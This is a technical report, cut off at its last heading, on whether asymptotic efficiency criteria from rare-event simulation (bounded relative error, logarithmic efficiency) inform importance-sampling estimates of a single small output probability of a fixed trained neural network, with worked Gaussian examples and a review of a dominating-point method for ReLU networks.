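# Whether asymptotic rare-event efficiency criteria apply to a fixed neural network

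## Rare-event estimation and what the two efficiency criteria say

Rare-event estimation uses Monte Carlo simulation to estimate probabilities so small that random sampling almost never produces the event. Its standard applications are packet loss in communication networks, failures of highly reliable computer systems, and large losses in finance and insurance. The same problem arises for a trained neural network. A developer holds the network's weights fixed and chooses a probability distribution over inputs and a target output, such as a particular next token for a language model. The developer then wants to estimate the probability p that an input from that distribution produces the target. If p is 10⁻⁸, a model that answers a billion queries will produce the target about ten times, but a test set of a million prompts will very probably contain no example of it.

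### Naive sampling

An estimator is a procedure for approximating p. The simplest one draws N inputs from the original distribution, runs the network on each and returns the fraction that hit the target. This is naive sampling, also called crude Monte Carlo. A single run returns 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p and its variance is p(1−p).

That variance is small whenever p is small, so it is a poor measure of the estimator's quality. An error of 10⁻⁶ is negligible if p is one half, but it is a thousand times p if p is 10⁻⁹. Simulation researchers therefore measure error relative to p. The relative error of an unbiased estimator is the standard deviation of one run divided by p, and its square is the relative variance. For naive sampling the relative variance is (1−p)/p, which is about 1/p when p is small. Averaging N independent runs divides the relative variance by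 N, so a relative error of 10% takes about 100/p runs.

Heidelberger's survey for engineers, *Fast Simulation of Rare Events in Queueing and Reliability Models*, sets a slightly stricter target of a 99% confidence interval that extends no more than 10% either side of the estimate. At p = 10⁻⁹ this takes 664 billion samples, and each further digit of accuracy requires 100 times as many.

With a neural network, the budget is usually far smaller. Suppose p is 10⁻⁸ and the developer can do 2¹⁶ = 65,536 runs, about the budget researchers have used to score estimators on small language models. The expected number of hits is 65,536 × 10⁻⁸, or about 0.0007, so it would take roughly 1,500 repetitions of the whole experiment to get one hit on average. The repetition with the hit would give an estimate of 1/65,536, which is about 1,500 times too high, and the others would give zero. Naive sampling is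 still unbiased, because these estimates average out to p, but no single experiment gives a usable answer.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling changes the distribution of the inputs so that the event becomes common, and then corrects for the change. Write f for the original density of the inputs, g for the new one and A for the set of inputs that trigger the target. Each run draws x from g and returns

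Z = f(x)/g(x) if x lies in A, and Z = 0 otherwise.

The ratio f(x)/g(x) is the weight, or likelihood ratio. An input in A that g produces a thousand times as often as f does counts as a thousandth of a hit. The mean of Z under g is the integral of g(x)·f(x)/g(x) over A. The factors of g cancel, leaving the integral of f over A, which is p. This requires only that g have positive density everywhere in A that f does. For discrete inputs such as token sequences, the same argument holds with probabilities in place of densities. Heidelberger traces the first use of the technique on computers to nuclear physics calculations in the 1940s by von Neumann, Ulam, Fermi, Kahn, Metropolis and their colleagues.

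Z has mean p for every g, so the choice of g affects the variance only through the second moment E[Z²]. The ideal g is the original distribution conditioned on the event, with density f(x)/p on A and zero elsewhere. Every weight then equals p, so the variance is zero and one run gives the answer. Using this density directly would require knowing p, so it serves instead as a target for approximation. A good g puts its samples where the event happens and follows the shape of f within that region.

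A bad g can be worse than no importance sampling. Heidelberger gives the example of estimating the probability that an exponential random variable with rate λ exceeds a level t. If g is an exponential density with rate 2λ or more, the estimator is still unbiased but its variance is infinite, because g rarely samples the far tail, where the weights grow without limit.

Variance also doesn't account for the computing time of each run. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (Huang, 2013) multiplies the relative variance by the computing time, so a method with half the variance but twice the computing time per run is rated equally efficient. This adjustment can matter for a neural network, because a sampler that needs gradients has to run a backward pass as well as each forward pass.

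### Families of problems and the two criteria

Simulation theorists mostly judge whether an estimator's relative variance is small enough by how the estimator behaves as the event gets rarer. They place the problem in a family indexed by a rarity parameter γ, with a probability p(γ) that tends to zero as γ grows and an unbiased estimator Z(γ) for each member. (Some authors use different notation, with a parameter ε that shrinks to zero.) This practice is close to universal. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, write that the theory "invariably" considers a sequence of problems whose probabilities tend to zero.

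Two criteria dominate. An estimator has *bounded relative error* if the ratio of its standard deviation to p(γ) stays below some constant as γ grows. It has *logarithmic efficiency* if

log E[Z(γ)²] / log p(γ) → 2 as γ → ∞.

Variance cannot be negative, so E[Z²] is at least p². Since log p is negative, the ratio can never exceed 2. If the ratio tends to 2, the second moment shrinks at the same exponential rate as p², its smallest possible value. For naive sampling, Z² equals Z, so E[Z²] equals p and the ratio is 1 for every γ.

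*Efficient simulation for dependent rare events with applications to extremes* (Andersen, Laub and Rojas-Nandayapa, 2016) gives an equivalent form of logarithmic efficiency that is easier to relate to the computation required. The condition is that, for every ε > 0, the variance divided by p to the power 2−ε tends to zero, so the relative variance grows more slowly than any positive power of 1/p. The paper also lists a third, stronger property called vanishing relative error, which means that the relative error falls to zero as the event gets rarer. This property implies bounded relative error, which in turn implies logarithmic efficiency.

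Bounded relative error means that a fixed number of runs reaches a given relative accuracy no matter how rare the event is. In Heidelberger's example, the relative error of one run never exceeds 10, so about 66,000 runs give a 99% confidence interval of ±10% at every level of rarity, whereas naive sampling needs 664 billion runs at a probability of 10⁻⁹. However, the criterion doesn't limit the size of the bound, so an estimator whose relative error is a million for every γ also satisfies it. Logarithmic efficiency is looser because it allows the number of runs to grow without limit, provided that the growth is slower than any positive power of 1/p.

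Whether the two criteria differ depends on how fast p and the estimator's second moment shrink. *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, by L'Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, gives two examples. In the first, p falls exponentially in the rarity parameter, and the variance falls at twice that exponential rate but carries an extra polynomial factor. The polynomial factor becomes negligible after taking logarithms, so the estimator is logarithmically efficient even though its relative error grows without bound. In the second, p and the second moment are both powers of a small parameter ε, so the ratio of their logarithms reaches 2 only if the second moment's exponent is exactly twice that of p. This is also the condition for bounded relative error, so the two criteria coincide.

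Terminology varies between authors. L'Ecuyer and colleagues use "asymptotic optimality" to mean logarithmic efficiency, whereas Heidelberger's survey equates "asymptotically optimal" with bounded relative error. *Rare-event Simulation and Efficient Discretization for the Supremum of Gaussian Random Fields* (2013) uses "strong efficiency" for bounded relative error and "weak" or "asymptotic" efficiency for logarithmic efficiency. In this report, asymptotic efficiency and asymptotic optimality both mean logarithmic efficiency.

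The idea of judging a sampler by its behavior in a limit goes back to statistics. In a sequential test, a statistician adds up observations until the running total leaves an interval (a, b), and the chance of leaving at the wrong end is one of the test's error probabilities. In *Importance Sampling in the Monte Carlo Study of Sequential Tests*, Siegmund (1976) estimated the chance that a total that tends to drift downwards leaves at the top. He simulated a reweighted version of the process that drifts upwards, and showed which reweighting is optimal as b tends to infinity. *Rare event simulation for Markov modulated walks* credits him with the first logarithmically efficient rare-event algorithm. Bounded relative error came later for some problems, such as sums of heavy-tailed variables, where a single huge term can cause the event by itself. *Improved algorithms for rare event simulation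 with heavy tails* introduced the first estimator with this property for such sums.

The fields that took up these criteria already had rarity parameters. According to the 2013 paper on Gaussian random fields, it is customary to choose a parameter "with a meaningful interpretation from an applied standpoint". In Heidelberger's queueing example, the parameter is the buffer size B, the maximum number of packets a switch can hold. The designer wants a buffer large enough to keep the loss probability below 10⁻⁹, and has to try several values of B anyway. In his reliability example, each component fails at a rate proportional to a power of ε, so shrinking ε corresponds to building the system from better parts. In finance, the usual parameter is a loss threshold. Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, describe a portfolio of options whose loss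 over a short period may exceed a level ℓ, and risk managers routinely ask about more than one ℓ. In each of these settings, someone may want to solve the other problems in the family, and that alone makes it useful to have an estimator whose computation stays under control across the family.

### The Gaussian tail, worked through

The standard example is the probability p(γ) = P(N > γ) that a standard normal variable N exceeds a threshold γ, which is the rarity parameter. The most likely point of the event is its edge, x = γ, which simulation researchers call a dominating point. The natural importance sampler centres a normal distribution on this point, drawing x from N(γ, 1) instead of N(0, 1), so about half the samples exceed γ.

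The weight is the ratio of the two normal densities, which simplifies to exp(γ²/2 − γx). For the second moment, square the weight and average over the sampling distribution. One factor of the weight turns the sampling density back into the original density φ, which leaves

E[Z²] = ∫ φ(x)·exp(γ²/2 − γx) dx, over x > γ.

Completing the square gives φ(x)·exp(−γx) = exp(γ²/2)·φ(x + γ). The two factors of exp(γ²/2) multiply to exp(γ²), and the shifted density, integrated from γ upwards, gives the probability that N exceeds 2γ. So

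E[Z²] = exp(γ²)·P(N > 2γ).

For large x, the normal tail P(N > x) is close to exp(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)). Substituting this into E[Z²]/p² cancels the exponentials and leaves γ·√(π/2), or about 1.25γ. The ratio therefore grows in proportion to γ, while 1/p grows roughly like exp(γ²/2), so the estimator is logarithmically efficient but does not have bounded relative error.

The growth is linear because the share of draws that land in the important region shrinks like 1/γ. When N exceeds a large γ, it usually does so by only about 1/γ, but the sampler N(γ, 1) spreads its draws over a width of about 1 whatever γ is.

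The values below are exact. The number of runs needed for a 10% relative error in the average is the relative variance divided by 0.01.

| γ | p | E[Z²]/p² | log E[Z²]/log p | Runs, N(γ, 1) | Runs, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 3.3 | 1.68 | 230 | 4,300 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 | 1.84 | 450 | 3.2 million |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.9 | 1.90 | 690 | 1.0 × 10¹¹ |
| 8 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10.3 | 1.93 | 930 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
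| 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | 12.7 | 1.95 | 1,200 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

At γ = 6, where p is about one in a billion, roughly 700 runs give the accuracy that would otherwise take a hundred billion. The fifth column does not level off, so bounded relative error fails, but the failure is too small to matter in practice. The logarithmic ratio approaches 2 slowly and is still below 2 at a probability of 10⁻²³.

Nagaraj, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient Estimation in the Tails of Gaussian Copulas*, study the same sampler and state that the ratio grows like γ² instead of 1.25γ. The exact values do not fit that rate, which would put the ratio near 100 at γ = 10, but the classification is the same under either rate. To obtain bounded relative error, they replace the normal sampler with a shifted and rescaled exponential one, which follows the shape of the tail just beyond the dominating point. In one dimension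 this means drawing x = γ + Y/γ, where Y is a standard exponential variable, as Ahn and colleagues also do. A direct calculation gives a relative variance of about 0.003 at γ = 6, so a single run has a relative error near 5%, and both tend to zero as γ grows.

All of this depends on knowing where the event is. If the event becomes "N is above 6 or below −6", p doubles, but the sampler N(6, 1) reaches the lower piece only about twice in 10³³ runs. In any feasible experiment the estimate settles near 10⁻⁹, half the true value, and the sample variance looks as good as before. The true relative variance is around 5 × 10³², far worse than that of naive sampling, because the weights in the lower piece are enormous. The sampler fails both criteria, as it should, but they use the exact second moment, which a practitioner with a complicated model does not have. Choi and Glynn warn of this situation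 in particular, where the samples hit the event often, with moderate weights, but miss its most probable region. The usual remedy is a mixture with one component for each dominating point, which requires finding all of those points first.

The sample variance can be unreliable even when the samples miss no part of the event. L'Ecuyer and colleagues point out that the relative variance is often harder to estimate than the mean, and that neither criterion controls the variance of the sample variance as the event gets rarer. To control it, they propose stronger criteria on higher moments, which are also defined as limits in the rarity parameter.

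### One row of the table

The figure 7.9 at γ = 6 is the second moment of one estimator divided by the square of one probability, so it involves no limit. Somebody who cared only about P(N > 6) could compute it and read off the 700 runs without considering any other threshold. Logarithmic efficiency concerns how the ratio grows down the column as γ increases without bound.

Heidelberger notes that at a fixed level of rarity, another sampler may have a lower variance than the asymptotically optimal one, because the limit ignores constants. Fuh, Jia and Kou (2023), in *A General Framework for Importance Sampling with Markov Random Walks*, make a similar criticism for probabilities between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, which are common in finance and epidemiology. The classical method picks the sampler with the best exponential decay rate, which at these probabilities may be some way from the sampler with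 the smallest variance. Yet the task is often to estimate a single probability. *On asymptotically efficient simulation of large deviation probabilities* addresses how to estimate the probability of a fixed set by simulation at one fixed value ε₀ of the parameter, and then examines when the estimator is asymptotically efficient over the family.

In queueing or finance, it is easy to extend a single problem to a family, since the buffer size or loss threshold is already a parameter of the model. A trained network with a stated input distribution and one target token has no such parameter. Its weights are fixed, the target token either ranks first or does not, and p is a single number. If a network's output is a continuous score, a threshold on the score can serve as γ, as in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020), but a developer who wants to know how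 often one token appears has not asked about a threshold. Some sample-size guarantees also hold at a fixed probability and need no family. It is therefore an open question whether bounded relative error and logarithmic efficiency are informative about an estimator of that one p, and what should replace them if they are not.

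## The case that a limit says nothing about one network

A sceptic can argue that bounded relative error and logarithmic efficiency are irrelevant to a single trained network, because both criteria describe what happens as p(γ) tends to zero and the network's p is fixed. Three arguments support this view. None is specific to neural networks, and statisticians and cryptographers have run into the same difficulty.

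### Every estimator passes at a single probability

Suppose the family contains only the network itself. Bounded relative error then requires a single number, the relative error at p, to be below some constant. Every estimator with finite variance meets this requirement, because the constant can be as large as we like. This includes naive sampling, whose relative error at p = 10⁻⁸ is 10,000.

Only an estimator with infinite variance fails the criterion, such as Heidelberger's exponential sampler with too high a rate. But a language model has finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the second moment of an importance sampler is a sum of finitely many terms. Every term is finite if the sampler gives each triggering prompt a nonzero probability, which unbiasedness already requires. The criterion therefore accepts every unbiased importance sampler for that model, however large its variance.

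Logarithmic efficiency doesn't apply to a single network, because its definition requires p(γ) to tend to zero. A developer could still compute log E[Z²]/log p for the network, but the definition gives no threshold for judging that ratio at a fixed probability. The same ratio can also correspond to very different numbers of runs. In the Gaussian example, the ratio was 1.90 at a probability of 10⁻⁹, and 700 runs gave 10% accuracy. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a ratio of 1.90 would require a trillion runs for the same accuracy.

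### Changing one member of a family

Placing the network in a larger family, at some value γ₀, doesn't make the limit informative about that network, because the limit doesn't depend on what happens at γ₀. If the estimator at γ₀ in a logarithmically efficient family is replaced with any other unbiased estimator of finite variance, the family is still logarithmically efficient.

In the Gaussian example, a researcher could sample from N(γ, 1) at every threshold except γ = 6 and use naive sampling there. This method is logarithmically efficient, but it needs a hundred billion runs at γ = 6. A method that uses N(6, 1) at γ = 6 and naive sampling at every other threshold needs 700 runs at γ = 6, even though it is inefficient. Any estimator for the network therefore belongs to both efficient and inefficient families, so belonging to an efficient family is no evidence that the estimator is good.

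Analysts have long known that a limit does not constrain any particular term of a sequence. In *Cursus asymptotiek*, a lecture course at Eindhoven, de Bruijn (1957) notes that Stirling's formula, by which the ratio of n! to e⁻ⁿnⁿ√(2πn) tends to 1, is a statement about infinitely many values of n that "does not state anything about any special value of n". In *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, Geyer (2012) points out that an estimator that equals 42 for every sample size below 10¹⁰, and the maximum likelihood estimate from then on, has exactly the same asymptotic properties as maximum likelihood.

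Nobody would propose such an estimator, but the definitions allow it. A defender may want to add a requirement that one natural rule cover the whole family, though "natural" is hard to define precisely.

### The constant estimator

The constant estimator is a program that prints the correct value of p without running the network. It is unbiased, has zero variance and takes almost no computing time, so it beats every other estimator for this network. It certainly exists, because p is a number and some program prints that number, but nobody knows which program it is.

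Comparing estimators on one network alone would be useless, because the constant estimator, which prints a single number, would always win. An estimator's merit must therefore depend on whether the same procedure works on a set of problems. Two networks with different values of p are enough, since the constant estimator must be wrong about at least one of them.

This also applies to a sceptic who would rather score estimators against known probabilities. An estimator that always returns p gets a perfect score on one network whose probability is known to be p, and a table of a hundred answers gets a perfect score on a benchmark of a hundred networks. A careful benchmark designer prevents this by fixing the estimators before computing the answers, or by holding some problems back, because the score matters only as evidence about other problems, especially those where nobody knows the answer.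 Anyone who relies on scores can therefore do without a limit, but must still say which family of problems the benchmark represents and why the network of interest resembles them.

### Statistics at one sample size

Statisticians routinely prove theorems in which the sample size n tends to infinity, and then apply them to one data set with one n. Van der Vaart (2012) distinguishes two uses of the resulting approximations in the introductory chapter of the textbook *Asymptotic Statistics*. They supply approximate tests and confidence regions, and they let theorists compare the quality of statistical procedures. His example of the first use is the t-test. Statisticians know the exact distribution of the test statistic only if the observations are normal, but with enough observations they can take critical values from the normal distribution anyway, because the statistic's distribution converges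 to it whenever the variance is finite.

Rare-event efficiency criteria are for comparing procedures. The statistician Klaassen observes that data always come in finite amounts, so statistics should mainly study finite samples. But finite-sample problems are usually too hard, so asymptotic statistics has become the benchmark for comparing techniques.

Geyer quotes the theorist Lucien Le Cam, who called limit theorems "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n". Geyer adds that for some data it isn't clear what a growing n would mean. A data set on the school districts of Minnesota, for example, could grow only if the state gained territory. An animal pedigree with no regular structure has no obvious larger version either, and neither does a trained network.

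Geyer instead examines the problem at hand. The usual normal approximation holds at any sample size if the log likelihood of the actual model is close to a quadratic with constant curvature. He treats asymptotic theory as a heuristic for choosing a procedure, then checks the procedure by simulating new data sets from the fitted model. For a pedigree of 500 individuals, the simulations showed a bias that needed correcting. For 2,000 individuals, the bias was gone and simulation could no longer improve on the asymptotic answer.

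Geyer's remedy is sound, but it carries over to rare events only in part. Simulating a fitted model takes a statistician little computation, and the error rates of interest are typically a few per cent. To check a rare-event estimator in the same way, a developer needs an independent value of p, and naive sampling would need too many samples to supply one, which is why the developer needs a special estimator in the first place. Repeating the estimator isn't a sufficient check, because all the repetitions may miss the same region.

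### Collisions in one fixed hash function

The constant estimator has a close counterpart in cryptography. A hash function turns a string of any length into a string of fixed length, and a collision is a pair of different inputs with the same output. Designers want functions for which finding a collision is infeasible. But there are more inputs than outputs, so collisions exist, and a very short program can print one that is written into its code. Rogaway (2007) explains in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that every fixed hash function therefore has an efficient program that outputs a collision. When people call a hash function collision-resistant, they mean that nobody knows such a program, and that is hard to define mathematically.

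Cryptographers traditionally avoid this problem by defining security for a family of hash functions, each with its own public key. An attacker must then find a collision for a randomly drawn key, so hard-coding one colliding pair no longer suffices. Rogaway considers how the standard function SHA-1 might count as a random member of such a family. One could treat its 160-bit starting constant as the key, or imagine that the US standards agency NIST picked SHA-1 at random from a set of possible designs. He finds both accounts unappealing because the constant doesn't look random, NIST never indicated that it had sampled anything, and nobody can say what the other designs would be. A sceptic can raise the same kind of objection to a family that someone constructs around an already trained network.

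Rogaway keeps the hash function fixed and changes the form of the theorem. In one of his examples, a signature scheme hashes a message and then signs the hash. He gives an explicit recipe that turns any program for forging these signatures into two others, one that looks for collisions in the hash function and one that attacks the underlying signature scheme. Their success probabilities add up to at least the forger's, and they take only slightly more time. Anyone who can forge signatures can therefore also find collisions or break the underlying scheme. The theorem is informative even though a program that prints a collision exists, because nobody knows that program.

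His treatment also has no yes-or-no definition of security. Each attacker has a numerical advantage, and theorems relate that number to the attacker's running time and number of queries. Cryptographers call this approach concrete security. It also works for a fixed cipher, without requiring any parameter to tend to infinity. The advantage then measures how well an attacker can tell the cipher, under a random key, from a truly random function.

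Rogaway shows that an asymptotic version without keys is also possible if a single program must attack every output length. A finite program can't store a collision for each of infinitely many lengths, just as a finite table can't hold the answers for an infinite family of estimation problems. He prefers the concrete version because a limit would take the theory further from the hash functions in use.

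The equivalent for a neural network would be a statement about error for a given number of runs. For example, if a search has found every region of inputs that produces the target, 10,000 runs give an estimate within 10% of p with probability at least 99%. Such a statement can be true and useful without any definition of an efficient estimator.

### The index as a modelling device

Defenders of the criteria can accept most of this. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021) write in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* that γ is "introduced for modeling purpose", so that they can discuss asymptotic rates. *The Puzzle of Asymptotic Argument*, a blog post prompted by Geyer's paper, proposes treating an asymptotic framework as a model of what happens in finite samples. Like any model, the framework leaves out details that its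 users hope matter little.

On this view, families differ in how helpful they are, but none is correct or incorrect. *Nine and sixty ways* (2022), a post on a statistics blog, gives the example of a clinical trial with 1,000 patients, a risk ratio of 0.7 between the treatments and a 90% chance of detecting the difference. As the number of patients grows, a theorist can keep the risk ratio fixed, so that detection becomes certain, or let the ratio approach 1 at a rate that keeps the chance of detection at 90%. The second option is better, according to the post, because real trials are barely large enough, and a model without that feature omits something essential.

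Sometimes the choice of sequence makes no difference. *Which infinite sequence?* (2023), on the same blog, discusses studies with a main sample and a validation sample, where theorists assume that the ratio of the two sizes converges. If the ratio stays within fixed limits and affects only the variance of the estimate, dropping the assumption leads to the same approximation for the actual data. More argument is needed if the ratio is informative, as when the number of babies per delivery reflects how common twins are.

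In rare-event simulation the choice can reverse the verdict, even with one natural rule for the whole family. Take the event that a standard normal variable N is above 6 or below −18. The lower piece has a probability of about 10⁻⁷², so p is still about 10⁻⁹. With N(6, 1) as the sampler again, the second moment is now

E[Z²] = exp(36)·P(N > 12) + exp(36)·P(N < −12),

with one term for each piece. The terms are equal, so E[Z²]/p² is twice the earlier value of 7.9, and the variance formula gives about 1,500 runs for a 10% relative error.

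This problem belongs to at least two simple families:

| How the event gets rarer | Event | Contribution of the lower piece to E[Z²] | Is N(γ, 1) logarithmically efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the noise in the input | N > γ or N < −3γ | exp(γ²)·P(N > 2γ) | Yes |
| Move both thresholds out by the same distance | N > γ or N < −(γ + 12) | exp(γ²)·P(N > 12) | No |

Both families reduce to the original problem at γ = 6, and in both the sampler is centred on the most likely point. In the first family, the noise shrinks and the two terms of the second moment stay equal, so E[Z²]/p² is always about twice its one-sided value. In the second, both thresholds move by the same distance. P(N > 12) then stays fixed at about 2 × 10⁻³³ while exp(γ²) grows without limit, so the second moment eventually increases even as p falls. The estimator is therefore asymptotically efficient in the first family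 but not in the second, although at γ = 6 it is the same estimator for the same event and needs the same number of samples.

Even 1,500 runs is more than needed here. Half of the second moment comes from draws below −18, which N(6, 1) produces less than once in 10¹²⁶ runs, so in practice 700 runs would be enough. Bai and colleagues base a new criterion, probabilistic efficiency, on this kind of observation. It requires the estimate to be close to p with high probability while the number of runs grows more slowly than exponentially in γ. The criterion therefore does not penalise a sampler for regions that no realistic experiment would reach. But it is still a limit, and a condition on how the number of runs grows does not restrict the number for one network.

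### When a limit does inform about one member

A limit is informative about one member of a family if the proof supplies an error bound that holds for that member. De Bruijn explains the logic using a function f(n) that tends to 1. The explicit bound |f(n) − 1| < 3/n implies that some constant A exists with |f(n) − 1| < A/n for every n, which implies the limit. Neither implication can be reversed, because each step discards information. The first step discards the value of the constant, which is needed to calculate the error bound at a particular n.

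The one-sided Gaussian example has a bound of the useful kind. For every x > 0, the normal tail P(N > x) lies between φ(x)·x/(1 + x²) and φ(x)/x. Using the upper limit for P(N > 2γ) and the lower one for p gives

E[Z²]/p² ≤ √(π/2)·(1 + γ²)²/γ³ for every γ > 0.

The right-hand side of the bound grows in proportion to γ, which proves logarithmic efficiency. At γ = 6 it is nearly exact, at 7.94 against a true value of 7.87. The limit follows from the bound and adds no information about that threshold.

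Explicit bounds are most valuable where direct checks take too much computation. De Bruijn illustrates this with an imaginary conversation. A numerical analyst wants f(100) for a function that is 1/x plus an error of order 1/x². A colleague who works on asymptotics can guarantee only that 1/x is within 20%, and a computer then shows that it is off by 14%. The analyst later wants f(1000), which would take the computer a month. The colleague's bound has shrunk to 2%, which is good enough. A developer who can check an estimator by brute force at p = 10⁻⁴ but not at 10⁻¹⁰ is in a similar position, but may have no bound connecting the two.

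For some rare-event problems, researchers have bounded the relative error directly, without taking a limit. In *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2018) estimate the probability that at least one of J events occurs. They show that the relative variance of a single run is at most (J + 1/J − 2)/4, however rare the events are and however much they overlap. This implies bounded relative error for any sequence of problems in which J stays bounded, but it also holds for a single problem. To run the sampler, the user needs a list of the J events, the probability of each and a way to sample inputs conditional on each, and a trained network with one target token does not come with such a list.

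## Families built from a network with continuous inputs

If a network has continuous inputs or outputs, a researcher can build a family around the trained network by gradually varying one of them. In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, the four researchers who later proposed probabilistic efficiency vary a threshold on the output. They keep the weights fixed and prove that their importance sampler is logarithmically efficient as the threshold rises. Their experiments, however, make the event rarer by shrinking the noise in the input. The two limits depend on different parts of the network, and either part may contribute very little to the probability that the developer wants.

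### The setting

Write g for the network, which takes a vector of d real numbers and returns one number. Its hidden units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region g is a linear function plus a constant. The input X has a Gaussian distribution, and the probability of interest is

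p(γ) = P(g(X) ≥ γ).

A classifier fits this form even though its output is a label. It computes a score for each class and picks the highest, so it makes a mistake when a wrong class outscores the correct one. The highest wrong-class score minus the correct class's score is again piecewise linear, and the developer's question is about a threshold of zero. The other thresholds serve only to define the family.

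To keep the formulas short, suppose that the coordinates of X are independent standard normal variables. The density of X then depends only on the distance from the origin and decreases with it, so the most likely point of the event is the one nearest the origin. A linear change of coordinates reduces other Gaussian inputs to this case and leaves g piecewise linear.

### Finding the dominating points

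As in one dimension, centre a normal sampler on the most likely point of the event, which is now the point a nearest the origin. The weight of a draw x is then

exp(−|a|²/2 − a·(x − a)).

The plane through the point a, at right angles to the line from the origin to a, divides the input space in two. On the side away from the origin, a·(x − a) is positive, so no weight exceeds exp(−|a|²/2). On the near side, the weights can be very large. A convex event lies entirely on the far side, so one dominating point is enough. A network's event may have several separate parts, and some of them then lie on the near side.

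The remedy is to search for further dominating points in rounds:

1. Find the point of the event nearest the origin and record it.
2. Discard everything on the far side of the plane through that point.
3. Find the nearest point of what is left, and repeat until nothing is left.

The search must end because each round removes at least one linear piece of the event. Each piece is convex, so when the search records a point in it, the rest of the piece lies beyond the new plane. The number of dominating points therefore cannot exceed the number of linear pieces of g.

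Each round requires the nearest point of a complicated set. The researchers find it by mixed integer programming, which is optimisation with some variables restricted to whole numbers. For a ReLU with input v and output y, they introduce a variable z that is either 0 or 1. If v always lies between l and u, four constraints reproduce the unit exactly:

y ≥ v, y ≥ 0, y ≤ v − l(1 − z), y ≤ uz.

Setting z = 1 forces y = v, and setting z = 0 forces y = 0. The solver chooses z for every unit while it minimises the distance from the origin. Similar constraints describe max pooling, and each discarded half-space adds one linear constraint. The number of variables grows linearly with the number of units, but the number of on-off patterns can double with each unit. Bai and colleagues stopped a search of this kind on a small digit classifier after a week, when it had found 100 points and an unknown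 number remained.

If the search finds r dominating points, the sampler is an equal mixture of r normal distributions, one centred on each point.

### The efficiency theorem

The main theorem of *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* assumes that the network is piecewise linear with a Gaussian input and that p(γ) is positive for every γ. Under these assumptions, E[Z²]/p² grows at most polynomially in γ while 1/p grows exponentially, so the sampler is logarithmically efficient.

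The first half of the proof bounds the weights. Let D be the distance from the origin to the nearest point of the event. Every input in the event lies beyond at least one of the r planes, and the sampler draws from the matching component with probability 1/r. No weight on the event can therefore exceed r·exp(−D²/2). Averaging the weight over the event under the original distribution gives the second moment, so

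E[Z²]/p² ≤ r·exp(−D²/2)/p.

This inequality needs no limit. It holds for one network at one threshold, provided that the search has found all the dominating points.

The second half uses the limit to show that p is not much smaller than exp(−D²/2). Once γ is large, the faces that meet at the event's nearest point stay the same as γ grows, and D increases roughly in proportion to γ. Integrating over the part of the event around that point gives a probability of exp(−D²/2) divided by a polynomial in γ. The exponentials in the inequality then cancel, leaving the polynomial.

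In the one-dimensional Gaussian example at γ = 6, the inequality gives 15.4 against an exact value of 7.9, so it is not very loose. But the degree of the polynomial can be as high as the number of inputs. For example, a ReLU network can compute the smallest of its ten inputs exactly. The event at γ = 1 is then that all ten inputs exceed 1, which has probability 1.0 × 10⁻⁸. This event is convex, with one dominating point at (1, …, 1), and the second moment is a product of ten identical factors. E[Z²]/p² is about 8,000, so a 10% relative error takes 800,000 runs, while a one-dimensional tail with the same probability takes fewer than 700. The theorem covers both problems, and both samplers are logarithmically efficient under it.

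### The experiments

The researchers first trained two-input networks to fit a smooth function on a grid of 2,601 points in the square from 0 to 5 on each axis. The event was an output above 500. They drew inputs from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ² in each coordinate, used 50,000 samples for each estimate, and reduced σ² to make the event rarer. For comparison, they used an importance sampler that draws points uniformly from the square.

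For a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, the search found one dominating point. As the event became rarer, the relative error rose from about 2.5 to 10 for the proposed sampler and from 5 to 55 for uniform sampling. To match the proposed sampler's accuracy, uniform sampling would need about four times as many runs for the most common event tested and 30 times as many for the rarest. In a second problem, where the event had two separate parts and two dominating points, uniform sampling's relative error grew from twice the proposed sampler's to five or six times as the event became rarer.

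These gains are useful, but logarithmic efficiency does not explain them. According to the paper, the relative variance of uniform sampling on a bounded square also grows only polynomially, so this weaker sampler meets the same criterion.

The larger experiment used the MAGIC telescope data, a public set of 19,020 records that each describe a gamma-ray telescope image with ten numbers. A network with two hidden layers and 20 neurons, trained to separate gamma rays from background cosmic rays, reached 87% accuracy on test data. The researchers took one correctly classified record, added Gaussian noise with variance between 0.03 and 0.1, and estimated the probability that the noise would change the predicted class. They found 217 dominating points for the network and 53 for a random forest trained on the same data.

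The researchers report tight confidence intervals in every case, using 50,000 samples per estimate. However, the captions of both results plots refer to the random forest, so the evidence for the network comes mainly from the text. The experiment also has no independent estimate for comparison. An exhaustive search protects against the most serious error, a missed region, because the search could not have ended if any part of the event lay beyond the recorded planes.

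All these experiments hold the threshold fixed and shrink the noise, whereas the theorem holds the noise fixed and raises the threshold. The two-input networks also do not meet the theorem's condition, because the researchers treat g as zero outside the square, and a continuous function on a closed square has a maximum. Above that maximum p(γ) is exactly zero, so there is no sequence of ever rarer events. The same condition excludes every random forest, since a forest can return only finitely many values. It also excludes networks whose inputs have a fixed range, such as pixel values, or come from a finite set, such as prompts of limited length.

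Bai and colleagues later supplied the missing theory for the shrinking-noise family. They hold the event fixed, set γ = 1/σ², and prove that a mixture over all the dominating points is logarithmically efficient if there are finitely many of them. Changing σ doesn't alter which points are nearest, so one search finds the dominating points for every noise level. Moving the threshold also moves the dominating points, so each new threshold needs a new search.

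### What shrinking the noise measures

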